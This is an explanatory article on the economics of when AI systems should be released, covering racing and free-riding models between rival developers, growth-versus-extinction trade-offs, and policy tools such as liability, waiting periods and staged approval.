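# Policy tools for correcting the timing of AI deployment

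## What does it mean to release an AI system too early, and which policies could change the date?

A company that has trained a new AI system must decide when to release it. An earlier release brings the benefits sooner but leaves less time to find out what might go wrong. Economists who study deployment timing ask which release date would be best and why competing companies might miss it. Policymakers want to know which policies could bring the actual date closer to the best one.

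Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Few firms can build one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. They also warn that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, which is a large part of why the release date is hard to choose.

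### From training to general release

AI development has several stages, which overlap in practice. The developer gathers and cleans data, then spends weeks or months on pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from that data. Post-training is further training that improves the model at particular tasks and discourages unwanted outputs. Engineers then build a system around the model, which might include a chat window and a filter that blocks harmful requests. The system is then ready for use, and its first users may all be employees.

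*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. At this stage, staff use the system in their work, often in a version with fewer limits than the public will get. For example, a "helpful-only" version complies with any request, and an internal research system may be able to run code on the company's own servers. Outsiders can rarely tell how long this stage lasts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded from scarce public evidence that companies sometimes use frontier systems in-house for long periods before releasing them.

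In a limited release, a developer gives only selected outsiders access to a system. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave partners early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could look for security vulnerabilities in software. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), Mozilla reportedly used that access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times the number found with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

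General release makes the system available to everyone the developer is willing to serve. Some developers also let anyone download a model's weights (the numerical parameters learned in training), after which nobody can recall them.

Used alone, "release" and "deployment" mean making a system available to users outside the developer. If a developer does this in stages, the release date is the date of general release. A rule about that date does not restrict internal use, and it is unclear how far existing law applies to it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats coverage of internal deployment under the European Union's AI Act as an open question. Economic models also tend to omit the internal stage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of firms that agree to slow down, new capabilities bring profit and risk only after a lag between the laboratory and the market.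 This assumption is convenient, but it omits anything that might go wrong inside the company during the lag.

### Why a firm might choose the wrong date

External harm is the damage from a system that falls on others and that the developer does not pay for. If a system helps swindlers take $100 million from their victims and the courts make the developer pay $30 million, the external harm is $70 million. In symbols, it is D − L, where D is the total harm and L is the part the developer pays. A developer that considers only L will find an early release more attractive than it should. But users often gain more from a good system than they pay for it, and a developer that considers only its profit ignores that gain too, which makes it less eager to release than it should be. A developer left to itself may therefore release too early or too late.

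Rivalry adds a first-mover advantage, which is the extra market share a firm keeps because it released before its rival. If two firms would have split the market evenly by releasing at the same time, but the first still holds 60 percent after the second arrives, its advantage is ten percentage points. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) traces this advantage to several sources. Users' prompts and corrections help the developer improve the model, and customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to switch. The paper also describes a feedback loop in research, where a laboratory with better models can use them to build the next ones faster, but a laboratory can get this benefit without releasing the model. The other sources vary in strength. User data, for instance, may add little where more of it soon stops improving the model much.

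A first-mover advantage encourages preemption, which means releasing early to get ahead of a rival who would otherwise do the same. Suppose both firms plan to release on 1 June. Either one can take the larger share by moving to 31 May, the other can respond with 30 May, and the date keeps moving earlier. Even if both firms prefer June, neither can count on the other to wait. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, bases its whole model on this preemption.

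Postponing a decision has value, however, when the decision is hard to undo and useful information is still arriving. Economists call this a real option. Competition makes the option less valuable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding whether to adopt AI, represents rivalry simply as a cost of postponing entry, and a higher cost weakens the case for waiting. The value of waiting also depends on what people do with the time. They learn nothing about the system unless someone tests it, and some faults appear only in use. Release is therefore also a way to learn, as long as the developer can still withdraw the system if the results are bad.

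### Too early compared with what?

The benchmark for policy is the release date that is best for everyone affected, counting the firms' profits, the users' benefit and the total harm, no matter who bears it. "Too early" and "too late" mean before and after that date.

Economists use two other dates for comparison. The joint-profit date is the one that competing firms would choose together to maximize their combined profit. The single-firm date is the one that a developer would choose if it had the market to itself. These dates can differ because a second model provides another chance of a safe product and another source of information about what goes wrong. Competition may produce yet another date, since each firm then chooses for itself while taking its rival into account.

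Two hypothetical firms, Alder and Birch, have nearly finished models so alike that any fault in one is also in the other. Each can release in March, or test over the summer, remove every fault and release in September. The table gives the expected results in millions of dollars, with profits net of the damages the firms pay.

| | Both release in March | Both release in September |
|---|---:|---:|
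| Combined profit of the two firms | 80 | 100 |
| Benefit to users | 100 | 70 |
| External harm | 90 | 0 |
| Total for everyone | 90 | 170 |

The firms split the combined profit equally unless only one of them releases in March, in which case it earns 60 and the other earns 20. Alder therefore does better by releasing in March whatever Birch does. It earns 60 instead of 50 if Birch waits, and 40 instead of 20 if Birch also releases in March. Birch faces the same figures, so both release in March and earn 80 between them, when they would have earned 100 if both had waited. A developer with the whole market to itself would have compared 80 with 100 and waited.

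This is a race to the bottom, in which both firms release early although waiting would be better for both of them or for society. Waiting can be better for society without being better for the firms. Suppose the courts become milder, so that the two firms together pay 30 less in damages after a March release. Their combined profit in March rises to 110 and the external harm rises to 120, while the total for everyone stays at 90, because damages only transfer money from the firms to the people harmed. The firms now prefer March even when they decide together, so an enforceable agreement between Alder and Birch, which would have corrected the date under strict courts, would no longer do so.

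A finding that firms release "too early" may thus mean that they hurt the public or only that they hurt each other. Choi and colleagues distinguish the two. Their model has two periods instead of a calendar, so they count the firms that release in the first period. Entry is excessive when that number is higher than would maximise joint profit or, on the wider benchmark, social welfare, and insufficient when it is lower. Entry can be insufficient because a firm may hold back and let its rival take the first risk, while users go without a worthwhile system.

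### What the policy tools act on

Two tools set the release date directly. A compulsory waiting period requires a fixed time to pass between submitting a finished system and releasing it. Under an agreement between firms or countries, each side voluntarily delays release on the understanding that the other will do the same.

A safety standard sets a condition that the system or its developer must meet before release, however long that takes. Under staged approval, a regulator first permits use by a limited group, then reviews the results and decides on general release. Regulators can also combine tools. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), choosing timing and liability together can lead to withholding the system, staging access or releasing it immediately.

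Liability makes a firm compensate victims after harm occurs. Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay part of that compensation in advance, as a premium. A harm tax, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, is a charge on release equal to the expected or actual external harm. Liability deters a firm less effectively if the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it could cause more damage than it could ever pay for.

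Governments can also reduce the reward for going first. Under a windfall clause, the leader shares its gains with the follower, so winning the race is worth less. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) discusses an equal split but notes that no government has the power to enforce it worldwide. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which make alternatives to the leader's system cheaper. Paying firms to wait leaves the reward for speed unchanged but gives them a reason to hold back.

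Any of these tools can push the date too far. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) group the basic options by when the regulator steps in: restrictions in advance, withdrawal from the market, or liability for harm. They argue that each could in principle align private incentives with the public interest, but how well each works depends on what regulators know at the time. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission had begun to accept applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the industry settled on light water reactors, which even then were not regarded as the most promising design for efficiency or safety. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society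 exposed.

### How to read a result from a model

Most findings about the timing of AI releases come from mathematical models. An economist makes assumptions about what firms want, know and can do, then works out which release dates they would choose. The conclusion holds if those assumptions are true, so they are the first thing to check.

Qi, for example, assumes that quality always rises with development time, that harm falls as quality rises, and that a perfectly developed system does no harm. These assumptions guarantee that later release is safer, so such a model cannot show that six more months of work would make a real system safer. It can show how rivalry changes the release date if the assumptions hold.

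Choi and colleagues assume that an unsafe system causes its catastrophe in the same period it is released, and that the firm can then withdraw it without further damage. This may be a fair approximation for a service that runs on the developer's own computers. It doesn't hold for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, so conclusions that depend on withdrawal don't apply to them. The model also treats the two firms as identical and leaves out how much each chooses to spend on safety, which might matter as much as the release date.

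The model in *The Oracle's Gambit* supports giving defenders a head start much more firmly than it supports any particular length of time. The paper calculates that defenders should have had Mythos Preview to themselves for 24 rounds of its game between a laboratory, defenders and an attacker. That is about 168 days under its calibration, and a different calibration would give a different figure. Across repeated draws of the model's inputs, however, some period of early access came out best in 80 to 95 percent of cases.

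## When is it worth waiting before release?

Even a developer without rivals has to choose between releasing a finished system now and testing it first. Choi and colleagues analyze this choice for one firm before adding a second.

### Release now or test first

In their two-period model, the system is unsafe with probability p. A safe system earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period it is on the market, and an unsafe one costs the firm L on release. Second-period profits and losses are weighted by δ, so the two periods matter equally when δ = 1.

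A firm that releases at once learns straight away whether the system is safe. It keeps a safe system on the market for both periods and withdraws an unsafe one after paying L. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p)(1 + δ) − pL.

The firm can instead spend the first period testing. The test never condemns a safe system, and it detects an unsafe one with probability b. If the test finds nothing, the firm releases in the second period. An unsafe system slips through with probability p(1 − b), so the expected payoff from waiting is

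δ[(1 − p) − p(1 − b)L],

or zero if that figure is negative, because the firm can then drop the system.

Suppose one period's profit is $100 million, an accident costs the firm $600 million and the two periods count equally. The table compares releasing now with waiting for a good test, which detects 80 percent of unsafe systems, and with waiting for a weak test, which detects 40 percent. Amounts are in millions of dollars. A negative figure under either test means the firm would drop the system and get zero.

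| Chance that the system is unsafe | Release now | Wait for the good test | Wait for the weak test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 120 | 78 | 54 |
| 20% | 40 | 56 | 8 |
| 30% | −40 | 34 | −38 |
| 50% | −200 | −10 | −130 |

With the good test, the firm releases immediately if the chance of a fault is below about 17 percent, tests first if it is between 17 and 45 percent, and does not release if it is higher. With the weak test, the firm never waits. It releases immediately if the chance of a fault is below 25 percent and does not release otherwise.

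The algebra shows why no level of risk makes the weak test worth waiting for. Waiting is profitable only if 1 − p is greater than p(1 − b)L. It beats immediate release only if 1 − p is less than pL[1 − δ(1 − b)]. Both can be true only if 1 − b is less than 1 − δ(1 − b), which rearranges to

b > δ/(1 + δ).

When the two periods count equally, waiting is worthwhile only if the test removes more than half of the expected accident cost. A firm that waits gives up one of the two periods in which a safe system could have earned money, which halves its possible profit.

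A heavier weight on the second period raises the threshold. At δ = 4, a test must detect more than 80 percent of unsafe systems, because the model also counts a second-period accident four times as heavily, so the harm from an early trial on real users counts for comparatively little. That weighting is reasonable if the second period is longer and exposes more people. But if accidents counted equally in both periods and only second-period profits were weighted more heavily, the same derivation would give a threshold of 1/(1 + δ), and the test would need to detect just over 20 percent of unsafe systems.

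Early release can be worthwhile even when the firm expects to lose money at first. In the 20 percent row of the table, the firm expects to lose $40 million in the first period. It accepts this because it will then know for certain whether the system is safe, and it has an 80 percent chance of earning another $100 million. However, Choi and colleagues point out in a footnote that this information is worth nothing to a firm that cannot withdraw its system. Such a firm would expect to lose $40 million in each period, so releasing now would be worth −$80 million. Waiting for the weak test, which is worth $8 million, would then be the better choice, even though the test's detection rate is below one half.

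In the model, the firm discards a system that fails the test, but a real developer would try to fix it. If every repair worked, waiting for the good test in the 20 percent row would be worth 72 instead of 56. Real tests also raise false alarms, which would make waiting less attractive.

The calculation for society has the same form, with 1 + C replacing the firm's profit and total harm D replacing L. None of these terms appears in the threshold, so a test that is too weak for the firm to wait for is also too weak for society. The acceptable level of risk may still differ between the firm and society, unless the law sets liability in the right proportion to the harm. The warning about pre-release tests in the *International AI Safety Report* is a reason not to assume that b is high.

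### Gradual adoption

A single release date is a crude choice for a technology that almost every industry could use. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how quickly the whole economy should adopt such a technology.

In the model, each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. Every sector using it then suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

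In one numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. By Bayes's rule, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40.

A sector should switch to a new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected damage from being stuck with a harmful one. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first, and the more dangerous ones should follow as the risk falls. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent.

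If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption in this model because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress means a worse disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay now has little effect on it. The result assumes that once disaster has struck, the damage exceeds the benefit in every sector. Without that assumption, faster progress can justify faster adoption.

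The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The 20 percent chance of disaster is the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, doubled to allow for lesser misuses.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation on social media, for example, could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms. A separate tax for each sector would solve both problems, but the regulator would need to know a great deal about the damage in each. A uniform tax cannot correct the order if the sectors most dangerous to society are the ones where firms have least to lose. A simpler rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from adopting until a chosen date, and leaves the rest free to adopt, can still improve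 on doing nothing.

### Learning in the laboratory and learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger only as time passes. They assume, "mostly for simplicity", that the disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover a harm only by using the technology. In his version of learning by doing, the chance of discovering an existing harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

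Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful technology does damage of 4 per period, and that there are two equal periods. A planner who could never learn whether the technology is harmful would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. Now suppose the chance is 28 percent, but adoption is reversible. Adopting everywhere loses 0.12 on average in the first period and reveals whether the technology is harmful. The planner then keeps it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.72 on average in the second period. Because this gain exceeds the first-period loss, even this pessimistic planner should adopt everywhere immediately.

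If adoption is irreversible and the planner puts the chance of harm at 28 percent, adopting everywhere would be a mistake. Adopting in half the economy is still slightly better than not adopting at all, by 0.03, because the planner learns something while the other half stays free to choose. A more optimistic planner, who puts the chance of harm at 20 percent, does better by starting with half the economy than by adopting everywhere (0.45 against 0.40).

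The table shows how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption in Gans's model, compared with adoption by a planner who expects to learn nothing. An optimist would have adopted even without that prospect, and a pessimist would not.

| How people discover the harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
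| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman justify delay by assuming that waiting provides information and that some adoption is irreversible. In Choi and colleagues' model, the firm learns something from a test and everything from release.

In education, the case for waiting depends heavily on these assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as an example of irreversibility, because once language models are established in secondary education, it may be impossible to remove them even if they turn out to harm learning. Gans argues that laboratory studies can miss later benefits. An early study might find that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, but it would not capture new forms of personalised teaching that could develop over several years. If both are right, it is sensible to try the technology in some schools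 first. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may help people learn about the technology or may add to the risk, and they leave experiments of this kind to future research.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Society could not learn from an accident that killed everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction is worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, society knows the risk, learns nothing more, and chooses only how long to run the technology.

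Jones considers a case where AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works. Society should keep using AI as long as the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption per person, is lower than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With these figures the limit is 10. Jones puts the current US ratio at about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar.

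How fast the ratio rises depends on the curvature of utility, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. The ratio then reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is about one in three.

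Logarithmic utility corresponds to a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1. If the coefficient is 2, well-being has an upper limit, however high consumption rises. The ratio reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent, so society should run the technology for only 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the coefficient is 3, society should stop after 2.4 years.

Small changes in the yearly risk matter just as much. If the risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the limit falls to 5. The United States is already above that limit, so the technology should not run at all, even with logarithmic utility.

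In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk and lets AI reduce deaths from other causes. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting for 10 percent annual growth, with and without AI halving the death rate from those causes.

| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
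| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Medical progress makes such a difference because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones says longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, his model supports great caution unless utility is close to logarithmic in consumption. Jones himself finds logarithmic utility unappealing because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption.

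His cut-offs show whether to go ahead at a given level of risk, but he doesn't consider waiting for the risk to fall. He notes that it may be best to delay until safety work can reduce the risk no further, at which point calculations like his apply. Acemoglu and Lensman include waiting, but they treat an extra dollar of output as equally valuable no matter how rich people are. They acknowledge that risk aversion would have a first-order effect on the trade-off.

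### What waiting costs

If a system is safe, time spent testing it deprives users of its benefits. Gans cites many studies in which AI improved productivity, especially among workers with less skill or experience. He argues that there is already good evidence of these benefits, while many of the feared harms remain uncertain.

Waiting also delays learning about effects that no test can reveal. A new social media algorithm, another of Gans's examples, might look harmless at first and change people's behaviour only after wide deployment. A test can show a system's direct effect on the people who try it, but not how everyone else adjusts once the system is in general use. If these adjustments are the main worry, a longer test mostly delays when regulators can see the problem and respond.

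The largest claims about the harm of waiting concern medicine. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers AI capable enough to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so delaying such AI would lead to many more deaths. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence arrived safely. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

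Those figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows safety work to reduce the danger over time, a delay is often better. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for various levels of initial risk and rates of safety progress, including these:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay |
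| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Rough arithmetic explains the 8 months. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5 percent of them die during a year of waiting. In that year, safety work cuts the risk from 20 to 18 percent, which raises the chance of survival from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so only a short delay is worthwhile.

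These results are sensitive to how much people value the future. If the risk is 50 percent and never falls, discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching. The size of the benefit also helps explain why Acemoglu and Lensman recommend such a different speed from Bostrom. In their examples, the new technology adds 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, whereas in his it makes the average remaining life 35 times longer.

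Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, it works better to let the results decide when to launch than to fix a date in advance. Developers would launch soon after repeated passes and keep working after failures. This helps only if they are willing to act on a bad result.

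In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's argument as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. One weakness of the argument is that Bostrom explicitly counts only the interests of people alive today, and so gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. A comment in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends this as one component of a fuller ethical view that is worth studying separately. Another weakness comes from averaging over lives. Jones observes that his own model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population, which many people would reject. Bostrom's simplest calculation has the same property, and would justify killing 97 percent of humanity for certain if the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years.

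Waiting would also do less harm if medicine improved without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

Most release decisions concern much smaller advances. If a developer waits six months to release a system that helps chemists find new drugs, patients lose the health benefits of whatever treatments it would have brought forward. Even those benefits would take time to arrive because, as Bostrom notes, many medical innovations must go through extensive clinical trials before they can spread around the world.

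A pause can also increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI capabilities could jump when it ends, and society would have had less experience with weaker systems. If the pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to accept another one when it would help.

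## Why would rival firms release too early, or sometimes too late?

A firm that waits can lose customers to a rival, which makes it want to release sooner. By waiting, it can also learn from what happens to the rival's system, which makes it want to release later. Choi and colleagues model both effects by adding a second firm to the two-period choice between releasing now and testing first.

### The rules of the two-firm model

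This example uses Alder and Birch again, with new numbers. Each has a finished system that is unsafe with probability p. Without knowing what the other will do, each decides whether to release in the first period or spend that period testing.

As in the one-firm model, a firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe system, or pays L for an unsafe one and then withdraws it. If both firms are in the market, each serves half the customers, so each earns 1/2 or pays L/2. But if only one firm released early and its system was safe, it keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market when the other arrives.

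The two systems may also share faults, because developers use similar methods and often build on the same few underlying models. The correlation c runs from 0, where the risks are independent, to 1, where the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The chance that both are safe is

(1 − p)(1 − p + cp).

The table shows what this means when each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe.

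| | Independent risks (c = 0) | Similar systems (c = 0.8) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both safe | 20% | 40% |
| Only one safe | 50% | 10% |
| Both unsafe | 30% | 50% |

Each system is equally risky in both columns. Correlation changes only how often the two succeed or fail together.

### Why both firms rush

In the first case, the test is perfect (b = 1), so a firm that waits never releases an unsafe system. One period's profit is $100 million, and the two periods count equally (δ = 1). An accident costs a firm $100 million (L = 1), the first mover keeps 90 percent of the market (k = 0.9), and the systems are similar (c = 0.8). The table shows each firm's expected payoff in millions of dollars, with Alder's listed first.

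| | Birch releases early | Birch waits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alder releases early | 20, 20 | 31, 9 |
| Alder waits | 9, 31 | 25, 25 |

These figures come from putting round numbers into the paper's formulas and are not estimates of any real firm's position. The 20 in the first cell is the sum of three expected amounts. A 40 percent chance that both systems are safe, in which case Alder earns 50 in each of the two periods, contributes 40. A 5 percent chance that only Alder's system is safe, in which case it earns 50 and then 100, adds 7.5. A 55 percent chance that Alder pays 50 subtracts 27.5.

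Alder and Birch each do better by releasing early, whatever the other does. So both release early and get 20, though each would have got 25 if both had waited.

Two quantities explain the result. The expected profit from one period of untested release is

E = (1 − p) − pL,

which here is −0.10, or a loss of $10 million. The gain from going first is

G = δ(1 − p)(1 − p + cp)(k − 1/2).

With a perfect test, the order of release matters in the second period only if both systems are safe. In that case, releasing early gives Alder 90 percent of the market instead of 50 if Birch waits, and 50 percent instead of 10 if Birch also releases early. Alder gains 40 points either way. Multiplied by the 40 percent chance that both systems are safe, this gain is worth 0.160, or $16 million.

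If Birch waits, Alder gives up $10 million by releasing early and gains $16 million. If Birch releases, the two share the first-period market along with its accidents, so Alder gives up only $5 million for the same gain. When E is negative, there are therefore three possible outcomes:

- If G is larger than the whole loss |E|, both firms rush.
- If G is between half the loss and the whole loss, a firm rushes only if it expects its rival to.
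- If G is smaller than half the loss, both firms wait.

Changing the first mover's share or the correlation is enough to produce each of them.

| First mover's share k | Correlation c | Gain from going first G | Outcome when the loss is 0.10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.160 | Both rush |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.081 | Both rush or both wait |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.040 | Both wait |

The result doesn't depend on the 55 percent chance of a fault, which is very high for a system that a firm is ready to sell. If the chance is 12 percent and an accident costs nine times one period's profit, an early release loses $20 million and the gain from going first is $34 million, so both firms still rush. Liability can discourage a rush because a higher L increases the loss without changing G. With a payment for waiting, a firm would give up more by rushing.

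The race always makes the two firms worse off, but the public may still gain because users get a safe system sooner. With a perfect test, waiting is better for society as a whole only if pD exceeds (1 − p)(1 + C). If users' benefit equals the firm's profit (C = 1), waiting is better only when the total harm from an accident exceeds about $164 million, of which the firm pays $100 million.

### Rushing from fear of missing out

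The middle row of the table has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. With independent risks, each firm earns 35 if both wait and 30 if both rush. A firm that rushes alone earns 33, so Alder waits if it trusts Birch to wait. But if Birch rushes, Alder earns 27 by waiting and 30 by rushing, so it rushes too. Choi and colleagues call the worse equilibrium, in which both firms rush, a race driven by fear of missing out.

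It doesn't take much suspicion to start a race. With these figures, Alder should rush if it thinks Birch is more than 38 percent likely to rush.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes remarks about pausing development that the leaders of two AI companies made at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

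These remarks do not show which kind of race the companies are in, because Alder and Birch would both prefer a joint pause in both rows of the table. In the second row, a believable promise from each would be enough to secure one. In the first, Alder would break its promise even if it were certain that Birch would keep its own, so only enforcement would work. Amodei's concern about enforcement fits the first row better.

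### Why both firms may hold back

When a test is imperfect, an early release reveals information that the test might miss. If the two firms' systems are alike, the rival also learns a good deal about its own system, so it can wait and let the other firm take the risk.

Suppose each system has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, the test detects 75 percent of unsafe systems, the first mover keeps only 60 percent of the market, and the correlation is still 0.8. If Alder waits and its system passes the test, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 60 to 27 percent. If Birch has meanwhile released safely, the chance falls to 3 percent. If Birch's system has failed in public, it rises to 74 percent, and Alder stays out of the market despite its clean test. The payoffs, again in millions of dollars, are these:

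| | Birch releases early | Birch waits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alder releases early | 12.4, 12.4 | 5.4, 13.6 |
| Alder waits | 13.6, 5.4 | 9.1, 9.1 |

Alder now earns more by waiting, whatever Birch does. Both firms wait and earn about $18 million in total, although they would have earned about $25 million by releasing together. This is insufficient entry, and it happens because the firm that releases first pays for an experiment while its rival gets much of the benefit.

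Firms may also hold back hoping a rival will fail. If the risks are independent, Alder learns nothing about its own system from Birch's accident, but it has one fewer competitor. When a system is more likely than not to be unsafe, a firm that lets its rival go first has a good chance of having the market to itself in the second period. This motive alone produces too little early release only in a narrow range of conditions. With the same 60 percent risk and no first-mover advantage, it does so only when the test detects between 79 and 82 percent of unsafe systems.

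Free-riding makes the two firms release later than is best for them jointly. In the example with similar systems, the paper's welfare formula implies that release is also too late for society, unless the total harm from an accident exceeds about 1.2 times the combined one-period benefit of a safe system to its maker and users. Above that level, society is better off if both firms wait. Choi and colleagues find that when the two periods count equally and the possible disaster is large enough, waiting is best for society, so a race to the bottom then hurts society as well as the firms.

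### How risk, market share, similarity and testing change the result

The effect of risk is clearest when the two systems are exact copies (c = 1). The next table applies the paper's thresholds to two kinds of market, with L = δ = 1. In one, going first brings little benefit and the test is mediocre (k = 0.6, b = 0.75). In the other, going first brings a large benefit and the test is good (k = 0.9, b = 0.95).

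| Market | Chance that the systems are unsafe | What the firms do in period one | What would earn them most together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small advantage, mediocre test | Below 55% | Both release | Release |
| | 55–58% | One releases | Release |
| | 58–64% | Both wait | Release |
| | Above 64% | Both wait | Wait |
| Large advantage, good test | Below 53% | Both release | Release |
| | 53–60% | Both release | Wait |
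| | 60–64% | Both release or both wait | Wait |
| | Above 64% | Both wait | Wait |

In the 55–58 percent row, one early release is as good as two because releasing an exact copy reveals nothing new. In both markets, the firms choose the wrong time to release only when the risk is intermediate. If the risk is low, early release benefits them jointly, and if it is high, neither wants to release first.

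The paper reports a similar pattern for systems that are less alike. As the risk rises, the possible failure changes from a race to insufficient entry, and then disappears. If the firms settle on the better outcome whenever two are possible, no first-mover advantage, however large, can cause a race once the risk is above two thirds. Above about 73 percent, both firms wait, which is the right choice. Races are considerably more common if the analysis allows for fear of missing out.

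A larger first-mover share k gives each firm more reason to release early. But it doesn't make the two firms better off overall, because any customers one gains come from the other. A larger k therefore makes a race more likely and free-riding less attractive.

Similarity between rival firms' systems can worsen both premature and delayed release. If going first brings a large advantage, similarity encourages early release because it makes it more likely that both systems are safe and the firms have to share the market, which is when that advantage matters. If going first brings little advantage, similarity encourages waiting because it makes the rival's release more informative. Choi and colleagues suggest giving academic researchers wider access to computing power and data, partly so that developers don't all end up with the same kind of system.

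Better testing does not reliably prevent a race. In the base example, with k = 0.9 and c = 0.8, both firms rush however good the test is. If the test detects less than about 90 percent of unsafe systems, rushing also maximizes their combined earnings, because waiting would teach them too little. If the test is better than that, they would earn more together by waiting but still rush, so improving the test past this point creates a race to the bottom.

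With a smaller advantage (k = 0.7), the firms are certain to race only if the test detects between about 90 and 96 percent of unsafe systems. Above 96 percent, waiting becomes a possible outcome again, although fear of missing out may still prevent it. According to the paper, both failures usually occur at intermediate levels of test quality.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, firms cannot spend money to lower p, so it cannot show whether competition makes them cut back on safety work. Choi and colleagues call this an important subject for further research.

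A model of two identical firms also can't show how a cautious firm would respond to a reckless one. Real firms differ. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI because they were dissatisfied with how it handled safety. The model doesn't cover three or more firms either. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn have built a separate model of firms racing to develop AI, and market structure is one of the topics it covers, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

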